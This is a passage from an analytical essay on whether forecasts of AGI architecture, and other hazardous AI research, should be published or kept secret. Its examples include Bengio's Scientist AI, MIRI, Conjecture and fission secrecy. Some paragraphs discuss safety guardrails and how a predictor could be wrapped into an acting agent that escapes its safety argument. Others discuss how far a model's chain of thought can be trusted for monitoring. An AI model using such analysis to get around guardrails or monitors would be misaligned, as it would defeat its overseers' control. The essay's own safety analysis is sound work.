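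In a 2002 paper, Bostrom was similarly pessimistic about preventing any technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses partial measures too quickly, since door locks are useful even though a determined burglar can get past them. Nielsen also thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them more expensive to develop, without a direct legal ban. But nuclear plants are large and costly, so that example belongs in the left-hand column. An AGI that runs on a home computer would be much harder to discourage.

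Byrnes expects AGI code to become easy to run eventually, so he wants researchers to find unfixable problems while many years of development remain. But an early warning about an obscure design may alert builders who had overlooked it. This risk is smaller if a prominent person is already promoting the design.

Byrnes's 2023 criticism of LeCun's architecture was a warning of that kind, although he called the problem unsolved, not unfixable. It doesn't seem to have kept investors away from LeCun. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. The company promises technology that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT. One forum post is a weak test of what warnings can do, but the investment shows that a prominent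 researcher with a different idea of how to build AI can raise a great deal of money.

### Scientist AI and the companies

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but does not act, as a safer alternative to AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, and his colleagues hoped their arguments would lead researchers, developers and policymakers to favour this design.

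Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue more formally that the predictor at the centre of this design would be safe. The predictor learns from human text, but its training data present most sentences as claims that somebody made, not as facts. It estimates whether each claim is true, and treats the goals people express as something to explain rather than copy. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by their effects after release. Separate code handles any actions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of harm by more than a set amount.

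Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When untrained predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

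Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. However, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and one shared flaw could cause thousands of the mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training doesn't directly push the predictor towards causing harm. Nobody can compute either number directly, so builders can learn from the theorem what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but not whether it is safe.

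Bengio has had more success finding supporters than changing what the leading companies build. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking them to pause for six months, but they didn't. He then founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. At its launch in June 2025 it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). It announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025) and a donation of computing resources from the chip-maker NVIDIA in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

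*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Canada's AI minister had said that the government intended to collaborate with LawZero, but LawZero had not decided what its product would be. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, hoped to work with companies including the Canadian developer Cohere, and said that "maybe at the end" there would be a completely new model. This is evidence that funders, a supplier and a government were interested, but not that any leading developer had changed its architecture.

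Competition gives developers a strong reason not to adopt the full design. A company that did so would have to stop rewarding its models for results, a practice that has produced much of the recent progress in agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, an accurate predictor doesn't do the work that customers now pay agents to do. A guardrail requires a much smaller sacrifice, because the company can keep its agents and add a check on their actions. Bengio's campaign therefore seems more likely to change the software around leading models than the models themselves. Investors' preferences also suggest this. LawZero's first $30 million was about 3 per cent of what LeCun raised, and NVIDIA donated to LawZero but invested in LeCun's company.

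### When a safer design justifies publication

A prediction that persuades builders to use a safer design can be worth publishing even though it brings AGI forward. Suppose the first AGI has a 28 per cent chance of being safe, as in the earlier example, but would have a 60 per cent chance with the safer design. Suppose also that a leading figure's prediction makes builders 2 percentage points more likely to choose that design. The chance of a safe AGI then rises by 0.02 × 32 = 0.64 percentage points, which is more than the 0.48-point loss from speeding up AGI.

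This gain depends on the design staying safe. If half the builders who choose it later remove what made it safe, the gain falls to 0.32 points and publication does more harm than good. In this example, the safety has to last in at least 75 per cent of cases for publication to be worthwhile. Telling only safety researchers in private would not produce this gain, because builders have to hear about the design before they can choose it.

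Further training can undermine a system's safety. The safety expected of language-model agents weakened once developers began rewarding them for results. The safety argument for Scientist AI applies only to a predictor whose training never rewards consequences, so it would no longer hold if a company took a finished predictor and trained it to get results.

A company might not even need to retrain Scientist AI to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that someone could do so by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question, much like the simple program Christiano once imagined wrapping around a predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that hostile actors might do this, and that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against the resulting system. LawZero is now researching its own agentic versions, which the 2026 safety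 argument doesn't cover.

AE Studio now proposes judging alignment methods by whether they also make a model more capable. It expects models to keep learning after release, and thinks alignment will survive only if it adds to capability, because further improvement will then preserve it. Scientist AI's honesty might pass this test, since a predictor that misreports what it believes is less accurate. Its lack of agency probably wouldn't, because a company can make the system more useful by letting it act. This is less of a problem for a guardrail, which is meant to work alongside other companies' agents and doesn't require everyone to stop building them. There is therefore a stronger case for publishing a better guardrail than for publishing a powerful predictor and hoping nobody turns it into an agent.

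A safer first design might also matter only for a while. One commenter on Steiner's post thought a crucial question was whether autonomous superintelligent systems would all end up alike in the long run, however people built them. If so, a safer first design would provide extra time but not lasting safety, and whoever proposed it would have to weigh that time against the time lost by publishing.

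## Who should be told, and in how much detail

Someone with a correct prediction can share all of it with a few people, publish only part of it, or do something in between. In the earlier calculation, a leading figure who told only safety researchers did far more good than one who published. But the calculation assumed that the researchers would almost never leak the prediction. It also treated the prediction as a single item, although some parts may be useful to safety researchers but nearly useless to builders.

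### What alignment researchers need to know

Byrnes distinguishes what builders train a system to do from how the system learns to do it. In a comment on the introduction to his series on brain-like AGI, he said the series would discuss the first a lot and the second much less. His example was a neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write. Engineers can train one by showing it correct answers or by rewarding it. Byrnes thinks that this choice and the way engineers calculate the answers or rewards are very relevant to safety, and that it matters much less whether the network is a neural Turing machine or some other design.

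Byrnes hopes the exact workings of the cortex's learning algorithm are the last thing anyone discovers about the brain, because they would help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe. Nearly everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is trying to discover them. He knows he can't stop that, but he tries to talk about them as little as possible, which he admits he has not always done.

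Many kinds of alignment work can proceed with limited information.

| Alignment work | What researchers need to know | What they can mostly do without |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a reward function | That the system learns from reward, and what signals the reward can use | The rule by which it learns |
| Deciding whether to rely on the chain of thought | How much computation the model can do between readable steps | The data, code and training settings |
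| Planning audits | Whether the system keeps learning after release | How it stores what it learns |
| Building tools that read internal states | Much of the network's design, and usually access to the model | Very little |

A forecaster can therefore help with the work in the first three rows by publishing key design facts and withholding the instructions for building the system. Herd did something similar when he named better memory as a missing component of agents but offered the method for improving it only in private.

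This separation fails when the broad idea is what builders lack. If they have enough computing power and skilled engineers but have never considered a certain learning principle, one sentence naming it may save them years. Forecasters also can't assume that facts about what builders train a system to do are harmless. One such fact is that language models can be trained by rewarding them for reasoning their way to correct answers, so it falls on the safer side of Byrnes's line. Yet this method was the ingredient missing from Herd's account of agents, and it produced large gains once companies used it. Before publishing a class-level fact, an author has to ask whether builders have already considered that option.

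### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began keeping its research private by default. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares could not tell whether MIRI's theoretical work would help people build AGI. He thought MIRI should spread its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries a lower and an upper bound for each number so the user knows how large the error could be. That technique makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. The insights might instead be more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it can't recognise a cat in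 a picture by itself. He thought researchers might need many years to find out where an insight led, so he favoured potentially very long delays before sharing one.

He also thought secrecy would speed up MIRI's own research. Staff had been avoiding ideas that might help AGI builders, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew the discussions would stay private. If they could wait to judge an idea's safety until after they had thought of it, they would not have to avoid a large part of the subject.

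Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, and get outside criticism and ideas, and it would have less to offer people elsewhere working on the same problems. He still predicted a significant net gain in speed. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would be useful if only for the data on its consequences.

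The secret project that most excited Soares was a search for an AI architecture that could be aligned and did not rely on methods like gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. MIRI gave up the project partly because the work was going too slowly.

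The failure of MIRI's undisclosed project is weak evidence against secrecy, because nobody knows how it would have gone in public. But secrecy kept outsiders from looking for flaws in the theory and other researchers from learning much from the failure. Most of MIRI's other research at the time was also undisclosed by default.

MIRI later moved towards openness, though for other reasons. In 2021 and 2022 its staff wrote up many of their background views, and in 2023 it began to put policy and communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described broad public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. An organisation that wants governments to stop AI development has to explain publicly why it expects the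 technology to be dangerous, but it can do so without publishing technical research.

### Conjecture's access lists

The alignment company Conjecture chose a more detailed system in its first months. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) gives every project one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific people | A written list names everyone who knows |
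| Private | Specific groups, inside or outside the company | Nobody may post the information on forums or put it in a paper |
| Public | Anyone | Staff should still use discretion |

At Conjecture, chief executive Connor Leahy is the infohazard coordinator and knows about every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. A member who wants to let somebody new into a secret first asks the project leader, then gives the other members a chance to object. If they disagree, Leahy decides. Before staff publish private information, every member of the project has to agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Staff share secret and private information by word of mouth when they can. Anyone who intentionally leaks it, including a senior leader, loses their job.

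The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. Three of its five examples are code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to make training faster, and the fact that it is interested in doing so. These last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, as are predictions of AGI's broad class.

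Conjecture justified its lists by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 per cent (0.95^30).

The same arithmetic applies to the leading figure who privately tells a tenth of alignment researchers about a forecast. Steiner estimates that there are 300 people in the field, so a tenth is also 30. Suppose that after a leak, builders are as likely to act on the forecast as if the leading figure had published it. The last column gives the change in the chance that the first AGI will be safe.

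| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 30 do | Net effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +0.37 |
| 99% | 74% | +0.25 |
| 95% | 21% | +0.02 |
| 90% | 4% | −0.06 |

So private circulation loses nearly all its advantage if each recipient is only 95 per cent reliable. Telling fewer people does not necessarily help. With five such recipients, the chance of a leak falls to 23 per cent, but the gain to alignment falls even more, so telling them does slightly more harm than good. Telling a small group is worthwhile only if its members are unusually discreet or unusually likely to use the information. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because builders would probably take a rumour less seriously than a published argument, and they would hear it later.

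*Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, November 2022) reviews the company's first eight months. The policy bound all staff, and many people had praised it. But no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and Leahy and colleagues knew of only one that had done so privately. Conjecture had hoped that shared rules would let organisations trust one another with secrets, but this requires other organisations to have such rules. Meanwhile, companies kept releasing more capable models. Leahy and colleagues also decided to publish their other research faster and with less polish to get more criticism.

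### Leake's call to stop publishing

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, went further and called on people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Leake thought nearly all such work could help builders, even work meant for safety, because any design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from an unaligned one. Leake also argued that far more people, with far more money, were trying to build superintelligence than to align it. Leake wanted researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, not just whether it helps alignment.

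Leake rejected several common excuses for sharing dangerous ideas, arguing that an idea that is already public can still become better known, and that calling an idea dangerous also tells readers that it is powerful. Leake wanted trusted alignment researchers to share ideas privately, but conceded that nobody had built the infrastructure for this, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until someone did.

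Most of the commenters disagreed. One argued that if ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10 per cent even if every safety researcher switched to it. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own work might slow down by half. Leake replied that safety research can help builders disproportionately, as when reinforcement learning from human feedback turned text predictors into popular products. The commenter doubted that example.

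Another commenter argued that high-level ideas are worth little because builders hear too many of them and don't know which are correct. To decide, builders usually accept only strong experimental results or the endorsement of a respected researcher. This argument is reassuring about most alignment posts, but less so about architecture predictions. A prediction is a claim about which idea will turn out to be correct, so it becomes valuable to builders once they have reason to trust the forecaster.

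Leake later said the main purpose was to make people consider whether to publish, because some were publishing by default. That milder advice is easier to accept. Researchers did not adopt the stronger version, and in 2026 Byrnes, Redwood Research and many others were still publishing detailed work on how AI systems might be built and how to make them safe.

### Millidge's conditions and Byrnes's objections

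One reader of Conjecture's policy noticed that it explained how to handle an infohazard but, apart from its five examples, gave no way of recognising one. Millidge has proposed a strict test. He thinks people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence for all four of these conditions:

1. The idea substantially advances capabilities, by more than a typical paper at the NeurIPS conference.
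2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The field does not already know about it.
4. It purely improves capabilities, with no implications for safety.

Millidge's rule would allow nearly every prediction of AGI's architecture to be published, because a forecaster can't show that an unbuilt design works at scale, and people want these forecasts for their implications for safety. He allows exceptions, and says that someone who finds a completely new way to make training 100 times faster should generally keep it secret.

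Millidge supported secrecy until he saw how it worked. He mainly objects that people who hide an idea get no feedback on it, so nobody can tell them that it is wrong or that somebody tried it years ago. Because they don't intend to pursue the idea, they also have little reason to search the literature, and they go on overestimating how new and powerful it is. They may then conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to find, and hide more of them.

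Secrecy can also confer status. Someone who claims to have an infohazard appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can disprove the claim without seeing the idea. Millidge compares this to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start them. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Leaders can refuse to explain a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share. In the worst case, they can use secrecy to stop employees from sharing what they know about misconduct, or to threaten whistleblowers.

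Sharing secrets with a trusted group solves only part of the problem. Millidge expects such a group to be overloaded with requests, and doubts that its members will produce most of the important insights. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk in 1905, and he could not have built on the physics of the day if professors at a few elite universities had kept it to themselves.

Byrnes objects to parts of Millidge's test. He would not start by asking whether an idea deserves the label, because the danger depends on who says what to whom. He also rejects the requirement that an idea must already work at scale. An idea for a new paradigm can be real progress long before it works, which he illustrates by comparing the first rockets with modern aircraft. If AGI needs such a paradigm, this requirement could exempt the most dangerous ideas until it was too late to hide them.

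Byrnes would replace the fourth condition with the question of whether capabilities researchers will find the idea and publish it before AGI arrives. If they will, he advises keeping quiet and working on something else in the meantime, as he does for Secret Knowledge X. He points out that this is also a good plan if the idea is wrong, because the researcher will have spent the time on something more useful.

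Millidge and Byrnes disagree partly because they have worked in different areas, as Byrnes acknowledges. Millidge was closer to mainstream machine learning, where someone has usually already had an outsider's clever idea. Byrnes works on neuroscience that few people building AI follow. A forecaster could reasonably apply Millidge's conditions to a proposed improvement to language models and Byrnes's question to a new paradigm. Millidge's complaint about feedback applies in both cases. A forecaster who has told nobody should be much less confident of being right, and should probably show the idea to at least one person who knows the literature.

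### One person out of ten

If ten people independently hold the same harmful idea, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. When anyone in a group can act alone, the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

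Deciding together is an obvious remedy, but its success depends on the rule the group uses. The table also includes the case of a useful idea that each person has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging harmful.

| Who has to approve publication | Chance that a harmful idea comes out | Chance that a useful idea stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six of the ten | About 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 600 |
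| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Conjecture gave each project member a veto, so by this reasoning its staff would often have kept useful work private. A majority vote is much better in both cases. These figures overstate its advantage, though, because people who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes.

The ten people can vote only if they know about one another, and secrecy makes that less likely. Someone who can't find the others should at least ask why none of them has published. They may not have had the idea, or they may have had it and decided against publishing it.

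The curse also limits how much one person can achieve by holding back. If one of the ten decides never to publish, there is still a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, tried to persuade other physicists to withhold dangerous results before the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin had discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and suggested that physicists might keep such results out of the journals.

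In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University each found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with it, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Joliot-Curie's group published its finding in *Nature* that month. When Szilard and his allies pressed him to stop publishing, Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, since the American press had already reported related work. Szilard and Fermi's group then released their papers, which appeared in mid-April. A week later, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, the German chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives.

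One group's refusal was enough to end the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest. Joliot-Curie argued that the idea was already public, which is the same argument forecasters use now.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask for publication to be delayed. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because German officials also worried about the cost of purifying graphite.

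The physicists failed to hide the idea that a chain reaction might be possible, but they hid a specific measurement that builders needed. That fits the case for withholding details but not broad ideas. However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

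AI researchers would find it harder to repeat Breit's success in 1940, when he persuaded journals to withhold papers on fission. He needed the cooperation of only a few journals, and the physicists shared an enemy. Anyone can now post a prediction online within minutes, and some of the AGI builders that alignment researchers fear are companies in their own countries.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

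The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain the methods, but they said that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

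This was enough for defenders to act on. A bank does not need to know how an attack works to switch to a standard that resists it. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Attackers learned only that some widely used algorithms have weaknesses and that a search for them can succeed. That is still a hint, and the two companies found their results separately, so others may find them too. The companies may have gained only limited time.

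A forecaster who says "AGI will reason without words, but I can't tell you why I think so" is in a weaker position than someone warning of a flaw in encryption. Defenders of computer networks have replacement encryption ready, whereas alignment researchers who hear the forecaster's warning may have nothing to switch to. The warning is also hard to believe, because no agency checks predictions about architecture. Britain's cybersecurity agency was briefed on the encryption discovery and confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). One of Leake's critics suggested a similar check on a small scale, with a trusted third party assessing a claim about dangerous ideas without passing them on. This would also answer part of Millidge's complaint, because the third party could say if the idea was old or wrong.

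Withholding details can hurt defenders as well. In April 2026 Willy Tarreau, a software maintainer, told a security mailing list that he now fixes flaws quickly and leaves unneeded details out of his public notes. Perez (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that this also hides which changes matter for security. The people who have to install the fixes may then not realise they are urgent. An alignment researcher who receives only a vague forecast has the same difficulty deciding how much other work to drop for it.

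### What AI companies keep to themselves

Byrnes's advice to wait until others publish an idea depends on them doing so, and companies increasingly don't. If a company discovers the architecture of AGI and keeps it secret, its own safety staff can start work on it, but safety researchers elsewhere may continue to prepare for a different system.

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued against building AGI in secret. He had once worried that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

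Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish their most important internal measurements and let employees talk about how they use AI inside the company. He also wanted companies to give closely monitored access to models still used only internally to at least 10,000 outside researchers, who could look for dangerous behaviour and do alignment research on the systems that matter most.

One commenter feared that this would speed up other American companies and developers of open models, who could see which line of research was working, use the evidence to attract investment, and train their own models on the outputs. Another replied that the right comparison was with a rule for every company, not with one company acting alone, and that the main question was then whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. The second commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry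 already knew roughly what was happening, but that without a credible source, everyone else could dismiss the news as hype.

The first commenter was sympathetic but added that a demand for openness could hurt careful companies the most, because companies that take safety seriously may also be better at keeping secrets. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way.

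Companies could reduce this drawback by publishing the facts that safety researchers need while keeping secret how they build their models. For example, a company could publish an upper limit on a model's opaque serial depth, the amount of computation it can do between readable steps. Pachocki made a rough disclosure of this kind when he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This gave outsiders some idea of how far they could trust the chain of thought, though they could not check the figure. Competitors would also learn something if the published limit suddenly rose tenfold and the model became much more capable.

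While companies disclose so little, an outsider's forecast may be more useful to safety researchers than it would be if companies were more open. The leading company may already know everything in the forecast, but outside safety researchers and companies that are further behind may have no other source.
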